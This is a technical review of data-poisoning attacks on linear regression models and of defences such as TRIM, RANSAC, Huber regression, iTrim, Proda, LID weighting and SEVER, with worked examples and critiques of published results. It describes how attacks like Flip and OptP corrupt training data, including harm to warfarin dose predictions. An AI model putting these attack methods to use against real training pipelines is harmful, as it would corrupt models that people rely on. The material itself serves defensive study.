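For warfarin, the researchers converted the errors into changes in the predicted weekly dose. With 20 per cent poison, the median change was 139 per cent for LASSO and 151 per cent for ridge regression. For a tenth of the patients, it was at least 359 per cent with LASSO and 460 per cent with ridge. The paper's text gives 93.49 per cent as the average change for three quarters of patients, but the accompanying table lists quantiles, so this figure is the minimum for those patients. Even with 8 per cent poison, the predicted dose changed by about 75 per cent or more for half of the patients. No one received these doses, and the attack made no attempt to hide the damage, so a clinic that compared them with the old model's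 predictions would notice the difference immediately.

The attacker did not need the actual training set. Poisons computed on substitute data produced 0.89 to 1.78 times the MSE of poisons computed on the real data, except for OptP against ridge regression on house prices, where the ratio was 0.48. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, later called the "black-box" label for this setting a mistake and changed it to "grey-box". Alina Oprea is an author of both papers.

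### The test of four defences

Jagielski and colleagues tested four existing defences against OptP. The first two were Huber regression and RANSAC, both taken from the widely used Python library scikit-learn. The third, RONI ("reject on negative impact"), comes from research on spam filters. It trains a model with and without each point and discards the point if including it makes predictions on a validation sample much worse. The fourth was a robust regression method by Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), which looks for the most influential features with a calculation that resists outliers.

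The results below are for ridge regression on house prices. Each value for Huber and RONI is the product of two reported ratios, one for the damage from the attack and one for the defence's effect on that damage.

| Defence | Setting tuned | MSE relative to the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 60.22 |
| Huber regression | threshold | about 198 |
| RANSAC | size of the initial sample | 4.66 |
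| RONI | size of the training set | about 71 |

Huber regression made the poisoned model 3.28 times worse. RANSAC removed about 94 per cent of the added error, but its MSE was still 4.66 times the clean value, which may be unacceptable. RANSAC did much worse in at least one other case. The paper reports that RANSAC's MSE was up to 75 times that of TRIM, the defence it proposed, and that Huber's was up to 1,295 times that of TRIM.

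For the Huber threshold, they tried 1.1, 1.25, 1.35, 1.5 and 2 times the estimated noise scale. For RANSAC, they tried five evenly spaced sample sizes, from 25 up to the number of clean training points. They accepted a RANSAC model only if it classed fewer points as outliers than there were poisons, a number that a real defender would have to guess. They kept the best setting for each defence but did not say which points they used to compare settings. If they used clean points, the defences benefited from data that a victim of poisoning may not have. They optimised the attack against ordinary ridge regression and LASSO, so an attacker who expected Huber regression or RANSAC could probably have done more harm.

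The model was 18.11 per cent worse with RONI than with no defence. RONI suits attacks in which one example does a lot of harm, such as a spam message that contains every word in the dictionary. Regression attacks often use many poisons that each have a small effect. In the earlier example with 80 clean points and 20 poisons at (1, 0), removing one poison changes the slope only from −0.063 to −0.048. RONI's validation sample can also contain poisons. The poisoned line fits that mixture well, so removing a poison may even increase the measured error.

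The method of Chen and colleagues produced errors up to 63,087 times those of undefended models. It assumes that features are uncorrelated, have equal variance and lack heavy tails. Jagielski and colleagues rescaled the features to equalise their variances but did not correct for the correlations between them. The result is a reason not to use the method on such data, but it provides little evidence about how the method performs when its assumptions hold.

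### Were the poisons inliers?

Jagielski and colleagues say these failures happen because their poisons are "inliers", which methods built to catch outliers miss. Their example is StatP, whose points they say have the same mean and covariance as the training set.

That description fits the points only before rounding. If a feature has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, rounding turns the sampled values into equal numbers of zeros and ones, and the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.25. If the mean is 0.2 with the same standard deviation, more than 99 per cent of the values become zero. Rounding distorts yes-or-no columns less because they already contain only zeros and ones, but a rounded point can still place a house in two neighbourhoods or in none.

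The responses are a bigger problem for the explanation. StatP sets them to 0 or 1, and OptP, the attack used in the defence test, does not place its poisons close to the line either. Against ridge regression on house prices, OptP starts with boundary flipping, and its gradient pushes each response away from the original model's prediction.

If the factor of 155.7 belongs to the LASSO attack that reached an MSE of 0.369, the clean MSE was about 0.0024 and a typical clean error about 0.05. When boundary flipping copies a house priced at 0.2, it gives the copy a response of 1, which is 0.8 above the original price, or about 16 typical errors.

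The objective used in the later attack by Wen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It is zero when the added points are distributed like the clean data, and it increases as the added points move away from the original line. TRIM's good results are further evidence, because TRIM discards the points with the largest residuals. Poisons that looked like ordinary noise would be hard to remove this way, and they could hardly have multiplied the MSE by 60.

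The points in the 2018 test were therefore in-range poisons, not low-residual poisons. They may still look like inliers after the model has been fitted to them. A third of the 1,400 records is about 467, and a poisoning rate of 20 per cent adds about 117 poisons, giving 584 training points. The house model has 276 coefficients including the intercept. Without a penalty, the leverages of all training points add up to the number of independent coefficients, so the average leverage could be as high as 276/584, or 0.47. If the response of a point with that leverage changes, the prediction at that point moves by almost half as much. The poisons affect the fit jointly and lie near the corners, where leverage is high, so their residuals from the fitted model can be far smaller than their distance from the clean model.

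### Probable causes of the Huber result

The study did not measure why each defence failed, so the causes suggested here are inferred from its design. Huber regression most likely failed because of leverage in features that few houses share.

Huber regression can resist outliers with high leverage. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.HuberRegressor*, 4 of 200 points have extreme features and wrong responses. The true weights are 20.5 and 34.2. Least squares estimates them as −1.9 and 7.0, while Huber regression estimates them as 17.8 and 31.0. But those four points are too few to outweigh the clean ones.

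In the house data, the poisons can be a local majority. Converting the categories turned 81 variables into 275 columns, so most columns must be yes-or-no features. If fewer than 117 clean training records have a certain feature, the attacker can add enough poisons with that feature to outnumber them.

The mountain sites in the smoke model are an example, with 11 poisons and 10 clean records. Least squares sets the mountain weight at the mean, 52 per cent of the way from the clean records to the poisons. Huber regression, as calculated earlier, goes almost the whole way. If the poisons are far away, its squared error on the clean mountain records is up to 3.6 times that of least squares. For a single feature like this, the ratio always stays below 4 because least squares goes more than halfway. The reported factor of 3.28 is within this range, but a model with hundreds of features is more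 complicated, and the match could be a coincidence.

The threshold may have contributed too. Scikit-learn estimates the noise scale together with the weights, so poisons can inflate the scale and widen the threshold, as they did in the example with 80 clean points. This would explain why Huber regression gave no protection, but not why it did worse than the undefended model, because a very wide threshold only turns Huber regression back into least squares.

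A difference in penalties could also explain the result. Jagielski and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on parts of the data left out of the fit. Scikit-learn's Huber regression has its own penalty, which defaults to 0.0001, but Jagielski and colleagues mention tuning only the threshold. If they kept the default, the Huber model may have had much less protection against large weights than the ridge model, and this could account for part or all of the factor of 3.28. An undefended ridge model with the same weak penalty would have been the right comparison. The test on LASSO has a similar problem, because scikit-learn's *HuberRegressor* penalises the squares of the weights, as ridge does, while LASSO penalises their absolute values.

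### Probable causes of the RANSAC result

RANSAC probably failed because the house model has so many features that a sample large enough to fit it will almost certainly contain poisons. The five sample sizes must have been close to 25, 136, 246, 357 and 467. Samples of 25 or 136 points are too small to determine the model's coefficients, even though some of the columns are redundant. Samples of the three larger sizes contain about 49, 71 and 93 poisons on average, and the chance of drawing one with no poisons is practically zero.

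*RANSAC Revisited* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a related problem, finding the low-dimensional space that contains the clean points. RANSAC resisted adversarial points better than most of its competitors, but it failed badly when the assumed dimension was one too high, and it performed much worse with noise. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) offers a more general explanation for why classical robust regression fails: noise in many dimensions can make outliers hard to distinguish.

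The inlier threshold is a less likely cause. By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.RANSACRegressor* sets it to the median absolute deviation of the responses, which measures their overall spread rather than the noise around the model. For normally distributed responses and a model that explains 90 per cent of their variance, this is about 2.1 standard deviations of the noise. Poisons 16 typical errors from the clean model would be well outside this threshold, so RANSAC could have rejected them if it had found a good candidate model.

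Some of RANSAC's remaining error may have nothing to do with poisons. Scikit-learn's version fits ordinary least squares without a penalty unless the user supplies another model, and Jagielski and colleagues do not say whether they supplied ridge regression. With normally distributed features, k coefficients, n clean training points and noise variance σ², the expected MSE of ordinary least squares on new data is

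σ²(1 + k/(n − k − 1)).

For 276 coefficients and 467 points, that is about 2.5 times the noise variance before the attacker adds any poisons. This is only a rough guide, because the house features are not normally distributed and redundant columns reduce the effective number of coefficients. A well-chosen ridge penalty could avoid much of this error, and the clean model in the comparison had one. Running RANSAC on the clean training data would show how much of the factor of 4.66 comes from the missing penalty and how much from the poisons.

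## 2018 to 2021: TRIM and later methods that remove or down-weight suspect points

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM in the same 2018 paper that tested Huber regression and RANSAC. TRIM fits the model only to the points with the smallest residuals. Other researchers had published several alternatives by 2021, but most still judge a point by its residual, which is unreliable once the poisons have pulled the fitted line towards themselves.

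### The TRIM algorithm

TRIM needs the mixed training set of n + p points and the number of poisons, p. It then alternates between fitting and selecting:

1. Pick n points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all n + p points from that model.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept points stops falling.

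TRIM must terminate. Switching to the n points with the smallest residuals cannot raise the current model's loss, and neither can refitting, which minimises the loss on those points. There are only finitely many ways to choose n points, so the loss can fall only finitely many times. This could still take a vast number of rounds, and Wen and colleagues describe the worst case as exponential, but in practice Jagielski and colleagues needed a few dozen at most.

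TRIM tries to minimise the least trimmed squares objective with h = n, plus a penalty on the weights if the model has one. Jagielski and colleagues credit the trimmed loss to robust statistics and describe their contribution as applying it to regularised regression under attack.

### What the error bound covers

TRIM comes with a theorem that makes no assumptions about the data or the poisons, except that the poisons are outnumbered. Let ρ = p/n (the paper calls it α) and let M be the training loss of the clean model on the clean data. Suppose TRIM finds the best possible combination of n points and a model. Then there are n − p clean points on which that model's MSE is at most

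M / (1 − ρ).

The proof is short for a model without a penalty. TRIM could choose the n clean points and the clean model, so the best combination of points and model has an MSE of at most M. The n kept points include at most p poisons and therefore at least n − p clean points. The total squared error on the kept points is at most nM, so the squared error on the clean ones is also at most nM, and dividing by n − p gives the bound.

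Jagielski and colleagues give the factor as 1.25 when ρ is 20 per cent, which is a poisoning rate ε of 16.7 per cent. At ε = 20 per cent, the highest rate in their experiments, ρ is 25 per cent and the factor is 1.33.

The theorem doesn't limit the error on the clean points that TRIM discards, and there can be up to p of these. The clean points it keeps are the ones the chosen model happens to fit well, so their MSE may be lower than that of the whole clean set, although Jagielski and colleagues argue that the two should be about the same for any model and any large subset. In the earlier example of the mountain sites, TRIM could keep all 11 poisons and discard the 10 clean mountain records. The bound would still hold even though every prediction for a mountain site would be wrong.

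If responses and predictions lie between 0 and 1, each discarded clean point can add a squared error of up to 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the MSE on all clean points is at most M + ρ. For house prices, with the clean MSE of about 0.0024 estimated earlier and ε = 20 per cent, this limit is about 0.25, roughly 100 times the clean value. TRIM may do far better, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

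The bound also applies only to the global optimum, and TRIM can stop at a worse solution.

### How TRIM gets stuck

Suppose the seven points in the smoke example include two poisons, from boxed sensors that report 2 at haze score 5, and TRIM has to keep five points. The best choice is the five clean points, whose squared residuals add up to 1.90. If TRIM instead starts from one poison and the clean readings at haze scores 1 to 4, it fits the line 0.1x + 2.9. This line is off by 1.4 at each poison, 1.8 at the clean reading for haze score 3 and 2.6 at the clean reading for haze score 5. TRIM therefore discards those two clean readings and keeps both poisons. The next line is almost flat, with a slope of −0.015, and each poison's residual shrinks to 0.58. The selection then stops changing. The squared residuals of the kept points add up to 3.20, compared with 1.90 for the clean points, so TRIM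 has reached a local optimum but not the global one.

Of the 21 possible starting subsets, nine lead to the clean line, and the other 12 end with both poisons in the kept set and a negative slope.

All defences that select points by residual can remove clean points instead of poisons. If the model has moved towards the poisons, the clean points that contradict them can have the largest residuals, and removing those points moves the model further towards the poisons.

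Here a modeller could run TRIM from many random subsets and keep the result with the lowest loss, because the correct solution's loss of 1.90 is lower than that of any wrong solution. Extra starts don't help against low-residual poisons. With the pair used earlier, at haze score 5 with reading 5.2 and haze score 1 with reading 2.8, TRIM can keep both poisons and drop the clean readings at haze scores 3 and 4. The squared residuals then add up to only 0.67, so the clean points no longer give the lowest loss. The damage is small, however, with a slope of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the clean line and 0.77 without a defence. Jagielski and colleagues argued that poisons which survive trimming are close to legitimate points and do little harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later tested trimming against attacks designed to stay concealed.

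### The 2018 result and the order of the rows

Against the optimised attack OptP, Jagielski and colleagues report that TRIM's MSE was within 1 per cent of the clean model's for both ridge regression and LASSO. For LASSO on house prices, TRIM's MSE was 6.42 per cent lower than the clean model's. TRIM was also the fastest defence they tested, averaging 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with 0.33 seconds for RANSAC and 7.86 seconds for Huber regression.

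Two years later, *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, by Sandamal Weerasinghe and colleagues, gave a possible reason for these near-perfect results. According to the paper, the published TRIM code appended the poisons below the clean rows and used the first n rows for the first fit instead of a random subset, so TRIM started from exactly the clean data.

TRIM's starting subset matters a great deal when a model has many features, because such a model fits its training points much better than other points. The house model has 276 coefficients and about 467 clean training points. For ordinary least squares with normally distributed features and noise, the typical residual would be about 0.64 standard deviations of the noise for a point inside the kept set and about 1.57 for an equally clean point outside it. TRIM therefore tends to keep the points it starts with. A ridge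 penalty narrows the gap between these residuals but probably doesn't close it. A random starting subset would contain about 93 of the 117 poisons.

When Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows, TRIM became much less reliable. In one version of the attack on house-price data, TRIM lowered the average MSE by 38 per cent compared with undefended ridge regression, while the best defence in the same test lowered it by 87 per cent. TRIM's MSE was almost five times that of the best defence, which is hard to reconcile with staying within 1 per cent of the clean model. On one dataset, TRIM was up to 32 per cent worse than no defence.

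Another group, which also shuffled clean and poisoned rows before applying TRIM, still found it effective at lower poisoning rates.

### Müller and colleagues: what if the defender does not know p?

Nicolas Müller, Daniel Kowatsch and Konstantin Böttinger objected in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that Jagielski and colleagues had given TRIM the true number of poisons. A real defender wouldn't know that number, and it may be zero.

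Their own attack, Flip, needs no gradients or access to the model. In a substitute dataset, it finds the records whose responses are farthest from one end of the permitted range, copies their features, and sets each response to the end it was farthest from. With the five smoke readings as substitute data and two poisons allowed, Flip chooses the readings of 2 and 6 and produces (1, 6) and (5, 2). These are the two most damaging corners, and together they lower the slope from 0.90 to 0.06.

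Flip was designed to work against nonlinear models too. StatP moves features to the corners of the range, where there are few clean points, so a flexible model can fit the poisons there without changing its predictions elsewhere. With 10 per cent StatP poison, a neural network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Flip's poisons have the same features as real records, so no model can fit both the poisons and the real records.

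Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 datasets with 2 to 248 features, using four linear and three nonlinear models. They added up to 10 per cent poison, apparently measured as p/n, which corresponds to an ε of up to 9.1 per cent. With 4 per cent poison, the MSE of most models doubled. The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, which ignores small errors and counts larger ones in proportion to their size.

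With only 2 per cent poison in the warfarin data, ridge regression's mean absolute error rose from 8.49 to 10.99 milligrams a week, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20 per cent of the correct one fell by 22 per cent. Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. This is good evidence that Huber regression can resist in-range poisons when they do not outnumber the clean records that share their features.

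Müller and colleagues tested what happens when the defender misjudges p. They added 4 per cent Flip poison to the warfarin, loan and house data, then ran TRIM with assumed amounts from 0 to 10 per cent. The error on separate test data was lowest when the assumption was correct. Some poisons stayed in the training set when the estimate was too low. If it was too high, TRIM also removed the clean points that the model predicted worst, which may contain information that the other points lack.

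Their defence, iTrim, estimates p from the training loss:

1. Choose a maximum amount of poison and a set of evenly spaced candidate amounts from zero up to it.
2. Run TRIM with each candidate and record the training loss on the kept points.
3. Select the first candidate at which the loss falls by less than a threshold t from the previous candidate.
4. Return the points that TRIM keeps for that candidate.

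The idea is that removing poisons lowers the loss much more than removing clean points does. On the warfarin data, the loss fell by several orders of magnitude by the time the candidate poisoning rate reached the true 4 per cent, then levelled off. Müller and colleagues used t = 0.001 for responses between 0 and 1, and report that values of t between 0.0001 and 0.05 worked about equally well.

In the main test, the share of poison TRIM assumed and the maximum iTrim allowed were both set to 14 per cent, although the datasets contained at most 10 per cent. iTrim did better throughout, especially with little poison, but the comparison favours it because TRIM had to discard too many points in every case. On the warfarin data with 2 per cent poison, iTrim reduced the median error of the seven models to 8.51, compared with 8.49 on clean data.

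iTrim still relies on residuals, and it needs the poisons to have large ones. Take the earlier example with 80 clean points and 20 poisons at x = 1, a distance r below the clean line. The training MSE of least squares before any trimming is 0.1r². If r is less than 0.1, this is below 0.001, and no amount of trimming can lower the loss by more than t. iTrim would stop at its first non-zero candidate, which with the settings above means discarding about 3 of the 100 points. At r = 0.1 the poisons lower the slope from 0.5 to 0.425, and iTrim would leave most of that damage in place.

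### Nopt and the choice of error measure

Wen and colleagues' attack, Nopt, maximises the loss on the whole training set, including the poisons, whereas earlier attacks maximised the error on clean points. Nopt measures this loss against the loss expected if the added points resembled the clean data. It uses the same gradient method as the 2018 attack.

Tests of Nopt covered house prices, loans, warfarin doses and bicycle hire, with poisoning rates from 4 to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, Nopt produced a higher MSE than the 2018 attack on all four datasets and for all four linear models. For ridge regression, the MSE was 0.10 compared with 0.07 on house prices, and 0.15 compared with 0.036 on bicycle hire.

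It's less clear that Nopt does more harm. Wen and colleagues explain its advantage by its effect on the MSE over the training data, which is close to what Nopt maximises. But that MSE can rise without the model getting worse. Suppose an attacker adds the points (3, 2) and (3, 6) to the smoke readings. One is 2 below the clean line and the other is 2 above it, so their effects cancel and the line doesn't move. The MSE on the clean points stays at 0.38, but the MSE on the training set rises to 1.41. Harmless poisons like these can raise Nopt's objective as well as harmful ones, so only clean test data could show which attack is worse for predictions.

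### Proda: refitting from many small samples

Wen and colleagues also proposed Proda, a defence that resembles RANSAC but keeps a fixed number of points instead of using an inlier threshold:

1. Draw a small random sample of points and fit a model to it.
2. Select the n points closest to that model and refit the model to them.
3. Record the MSE of the refitted model on those n points.
4. Repeat for many samples and keep the set with the lowest MSE.

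Proda compares many refits, but it still scores each one by its residuals. Because it has many starts, it is less likely than TRIM to get stuck. In the smoke example with two boxed sensors, there are ten pairs of clean points Proda could start from, and at least eight lead directly to the set of all five clean points. That set has the lowest MSE, so Proda will choose it once it finds it.

Proda needs at least one sample free of poison, so its number of refits follows the same formula as RANSAC's number of draws. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and ε = 20 per cent, samples of 6 points require about 38 refits and samples of 50 points about 807,000. The full house model would need samples of at least 276 points and about 6 × 10²⁷ refits. Wen and colleagues describe Proda's running time as logarithmic, but the number of refits grows exponentially with the sample size. The times they report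 are the numbers of refits divided by 1,000, not measured running times.

The experiments on Proda used 300 clean training points and only the first 3 to 8 features of each dataset, reportedly because of limits on computation. Both Proda and TRIM seemed to do very well. On the bicycle data, Proda's MSE was about 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 0.015 for the clean data.

No defence can predict new points that accurately when the data are noisy. The figure makes sense only as the error on the points that Proda kept. Selecting points with small residuals lowers this error whether or not those points are clean, so the figure doesn't show how well the defended model would predict new points.

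This measure also explains why two studies disagree about whether overestimating the poisoning rate does harm. Wen and colleagues advise defenders to assume a high rate, such as 20 per cent, because the only harm in their tests was a longer running time. With 4 per cent poison in the house data and an assumed rate of 20 per cent, the reported MSE was 0.002, against 0.03 for the clean data. But discarding more points always makes the remaining ones easier to fit. Müller and colleagues used separate test data and found that overestimating increases the error. Their result is the better guide, although they tested TRIM and not Proda.

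Both groups agree that underestimating the share of poison is harmful. When Wen and colleagues assumed 10 per cent poison and the true rate was 20 per cent, Proda's MSE on the house data was 0.075, 2.5 times the clean value. Even the kept points fitted badly, so they must still have included poisons.

### Weights based on the spacing of neighbours

Weerasinghe and colleagues avoided residuals altogether. They compare how the points around each training example are spaced, using a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). When points are spread evenly over a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle gives four times as many neighbours. In a solid, doubling the radius gives eight times as many. The rate of growth therefore reveals how many dimensions the data occupies locally. If the k nearest neighbours are at distances r₁ to r_k, in increasing order, the estimate is

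LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ/r_k)].

The defence divides the average LID of a point's neighbours by the point's own LID. Suppose a point has four neighbours whose average LID is 1.7:

- If the neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the point's own LID is 1.7 and its score is 1.
- With distances of 0.1, 0.2, 3 and 4, its LID is 0.57 and its score is 2.9.
- With distances of 10, 10.5, 11 and 11.5, its LID is 14.5 and its score is 0.12.

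Poisons tended to have higher scores than clean points in the experiments, with some overlap. The defence rescales the scores to values v between 0 and 1, then fits ridge regression, giving each point the weight 1 − √(2v − v²). A point with v = 0.5 keeps only 13 per cent of its weight. Weerasinghe and colleagues tried gentler weightings, but this one did better on most datasets, probably because the data had enough redundancy that losing some clean points did little harm. The method doesn't require p, and it computes the scores before fitting any model, so a line tilted by poisons cannot distort them.

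They also tested a version that is given the score distributions of clean and poisoned points. A defender could get these distributions by simulating an attack or asking an expert to label some of the data.

Under the formula, a point scores high when it has a few very close neighbours and others much farther away. A completely isolated point scores low and keeps nearly its full weight. In Weerasinghe and colleagues' tests, the attack starts with copies of clean records, so a poison whose features have moved only a little stays close to the original record. This may be why the scores worked. An attacker who knew the defence could space the poisons differently, but the tested attack was optimised without taking the defence into account.

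They raised the poisoning rate from 0 to 20 per cent on five datasets: the house data, the loan data, simulated radio transmissions, the stability of a simulated electrical grid, and the performance of computer hardware. The table shows the change in average test MSE relative to undefended ridge regression for the attack that starts with boundary flipping.

| Defence | House (274 features) | Loans (88) | Radio (111) | Grid (12) | Hardware (6) |
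|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, score distributions known | −87% | −8% | −21% | −4% | −81% |
| LID, nothing known | −67% | −12% | 0% | −3% | −76% |
| TRIM, rows shuffled | −38% | −2% | +32% | −7% | −86% |
| RANSAC | +53% | +33% | +20% | −6% | −70% |
| Huber regression | +100% | +22% | +29% | −7% | −36% |

Huber regression and RANSAC made things worse on all three datasets with many features but helped on both datasets with few. This supports the explanation that the number of features caused much of their failure in 2018. The comparison is not controlled, since the datasets also differ in size, noise and susceptibility to the attack, but the pattern also holds for the attack that starts with inverse flipping.

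The LID defences were the most consistent, but they relied on data that a victim of poisoning may not have. Weerasinghe and colleagues used clean data to choose the settings of every method, and the LID version with known score distributions also needs examples of poisons. With few features, the range of possible LID values is narrow and clean and poisoned points overlap more, which may explain the weaker result on the grid data.

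According to the paper, the attack raised the undefended MSE on the house data by 25.6 per cent. A defence that then cut the error by 87 per cent would have done far better than the clean model, so the intended figure is probably an increase of 25.6 times the clean value.

In *Closing the BIG-LID* (2021), Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues extended the approach to nonlinear regression and reported better results than several recent defences. The method finds the training points that most influence the model's validation error. It then uses LID in a probabilistic model to repeatedly decide which points are poisons, and reduces their influence on the fit. Combining influence with LID could prevent the method from penalising unusual but harmless points. But like RONI, it needs validation data that the attacker has not poisoned.

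## 2017 to 2024: what can be guaranteed when features as well as responses are corrupted

There is a limit to how accurate any defence can be if it uses only the mixed training data. If an attacker can turn two different clean distributions into the same poisoned one, no algorithm can determine from the data which clean distribution was real, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. From 2017 onwards, researchers worked out how close to this limit a practical method can get and what it must assume about the clean data.

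### Two clean distributions, one poisoned dataset

The simplest case is a model with only an intercept, which estimates a single number from responses with normal noise. Measure everything in standard deviations of the noise, and suppose the true value is either 0 or Δ. If it is 0, the attacker adds poisons at the responses that would be more common under Δ. If it is Δ, the attacker does the reverse. Both mixtures then have the density

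(1 − ε) · max(φ(y), φ(y − Δ)),

where φ is the normal density. This integrates to 1 when

2Φ(Δ/2) − 1 = ε/(1 − ε).

The left side is the total variation distance between the two clean distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The right side equals ρ, the ratio of poisons to clean points. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, Δ is 0.28, so any estimate is at least 0.14 away from one of the two possible true values, however much data there is. At 20 per cent, this minimum error rises to 0.32.

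These poisons look ordinary because, at the 10 per cent rate, fewer than 2 per cent of them lie more than three standard deviations from the true value. They also do little harm, because an error of 0.14 raises the MSE by only 2 per cent of the noise variance. The median achieves this limit in large samples, since even poisons that all lie far above the clean data move it by only 0.14.

With several features, the result depends on how the clean features are distributed. For normally distributed features, *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) gives the best possible squared prediction error as a constant times

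σ²d/n + σ²ε²,

where d is the number of features and σ² the noise variance. The first term vanishes as the data grow and the second remains.

Rare features allow much larger errors. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) describes a feature that is 1 in a share ε of the records and 0 in the rest. The attacker changes the feature from 0 to 1 in an equal number of other records and gives them the opposite response. The data now fit a weight of R exactly as well as a weight of −R, so every method risks a squared error of order εR², however small the noise. In the smoke model, 10 poisons are enough to create such a tie with the 10 clean mountain records. A useful guarantee must assume something about the clean features that rules out this case.

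Many of the guarantees hold even if an attacker inspects the whole clean sample and replaces any ε fraction of its points, so they also cover an attacker who can only add points.

### Low-rank features and trimmed regression

In *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) assume that the clean feature table has low rank, meaning that its rows lie in a k-dimensional space, where k is much smaller than the number of columns. They criticise the 2013 method of Chen, Caramanis and Mannor for requiring feature variances that shrink as the data grow. The attacker in Liu and Li's test knows the defence, which makes the test harder than the one Jagielski and colleagues ran a year later.

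The defender first has to find the k-dimensional space. Let m be the largest number of clean rows that fit into k − 1 dimensions. If the features contain no noise, the outcome depends on a simple count:

- If p + m < n, an exhaustive search for n rows that span only k dimensions finds the right space.
- If p + m ≥ n, no algorithm can guarantee finding it with a probability above one half.

Suppose the smoke data also have a column for coastal sites that is zero in all 10,000 clean records. Without the 10 mountain records, the other 9,990 span one fewer dimension. If an attacker adds 10 coastal records, these and the 9,990 form a second set of 10,000 rows with the same rank as the clean data, so the defender can't tell whether the mountain or the coastal records are fake. When the features are noisy, with n clean rows and p poisoned ones, recovery is possible only if no wrong space fits any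 n − p clean rows as closely as the right space fits all n.

The second step projects all points onto this space and applies least trimmed squares with h = n. If the responses are also noise-free, the same counting argument protects the regression. A wrong line with zero loss would have to pass exactly through at least n − p clean points, which would then lie in a (k − 1)-dimensional subspace.

For noisy responses, Liu and colleagues state that the expected squared difference between the learned and true predictions is at most

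4σ²(1 + √(1/(1 − ρ)))² log c

with high probability, where c is a constant. This is a loose bound. Even without poisons it allows 16σ² log c, and more data doesn't reduce it.

The bound also seems to need a further assumption. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 clean records are mountain sites, and the attacker adds 9,999 mountain records with noiseless readings 50σ too low. The counting condition holds by one record. If the fit keeps the poisons and a single clean mountain record, that record adds about 2,500σ² to the loss. Keeping the 10,000 clean mountain records instead adds about 10,000σ² of noise, so the trimmed fit keeps the poisons. Its mean squared prediction error is about 250σ², while the stated bound is about 17σ² log c. The gap can grow without limit in larger datasets of the same kind.

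The exact algorithms take exponential time, so Liu and colleagues also provide faster approximate versions. *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (2020) finds that regression on the main directions of variation resists one poisoning attack if the data vary strongly in all of those directions. The modeller must still choose the right number of directions.

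### SEVER: removing points by their gradients

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced SEVER, a method that can protect any learner that minimises an average loss. It uses each training point's gradient, which shows how that point would change the model. In linear regression, the gradient is, up to sign, the point's residual multiplied by its feature values, so it reflects both the residual and the leverage.

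1. Fit the model to all remaining points.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the fitted model and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the average score is no higher than clean data should produce, stop and return the model.
6. Otherwise draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, remove every point that scores at or above it, and go back to step 1.

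The gradients add up to zero at the fitted model. If a few poisons have moved the line, the gradients of the many clean points no longer cancel out, so the poisons' gradients must cancel the remainder. Each poison then needs a large gradient, and together the poisons make the gradients vary unusually in one direction. The random cut-off removes each point with a probability proportional to its score, so on average it removes more poisons than clean points if the poisons have the higher total score.

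In the earlier example with 80 clean points and 20 poisons at (1, 0), least squares leaves each poison with a residual of −0.375. The rightmost clean point has a residual of 0.37, so its score is almost as high. All 20 poisons share the highest score, and the first cut-off removes them along with about 16 clean points on average, mostly near the right-hand end. The remaining points lie exactly on the clean line, so the next fit is correct.

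SEVER has more difficulty with low-residual poisons. If the 20 poisons lie 0.04 below the clean line and the clean responses have noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise contributes roughly eight times as much as the attack to the average score. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later designed attacks that stay close to the clean line, where gradients are small.

In each round, SEVER either stops or removes at least one point, so it needs at most n rounds. According to *Sever*, with probability at least 9/10 the average clean gradient at the returned model is at most of order σ₀√ε, plus the learner's optimisation error. The defender has to supply σ₀, which measures the spread of the clean gradients and is difficult to estimate without clean data.

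### Filtering the features before Huber regression

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, point out that general gradient methods of this kind give suboptimal error rates for linear regression. They go back to Huber regression and deal with its known weakness, leverage, in a separate step:

1. Split the data into pairs and replace each pair by its difference divided by √2, which makes the noise symmetric.
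2. Find the direction in which the features vary most. If the variance there is too high, remove points at random, with a higher chance for those that lie far out in that direction. Repeat until no direction has excessive variance.
3. Run ordinary Huber regression on the remaining points.

The filter ignores the responses, so a tilted line can't affect which points it removes. Poisons with extreme features raise the variance and become likely to be removed. Those with ordinary features may stay, but they have ordinary leverage, and Huber's loss limits their influence. This fits the result of Müller and colleagues, whose Flip poisons copied the features of real patients and barely affected Huber regression at low rates. However, the pairing in step 1 can nearly double the share of bad points, because one poison spoils a whole pair.

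For normally distributed features with known covariance, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

δ(√(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε)),

leaving out a term for the probability of failure. The Huber threshold δ has to be comparable to the size of the noise. Apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible dependence on ε. With a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the second factor is about 0.02, whereas √ε would be 0.1. If the covariance is unknown but no direction has a variance below 1/2 or above 2, the guarantee worsens to √ε.

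The same filter gives weaker guarantees for two other classical methods. With least trimmed squares, the error is at best of order √ε for a fixed poisoning rate, and with absolute loss it is comparable to the noise.

All these results require ε to be small and the features to have a bounded fourth moment relative to their variance. The second condition excludes rare features. If only a share q of the records have a yes-or-no feature, its standardised fourth moment is about 1/q, and the theorem tolerates less poison as this moment increases. The moment is about 1,000 for the mountain feature.

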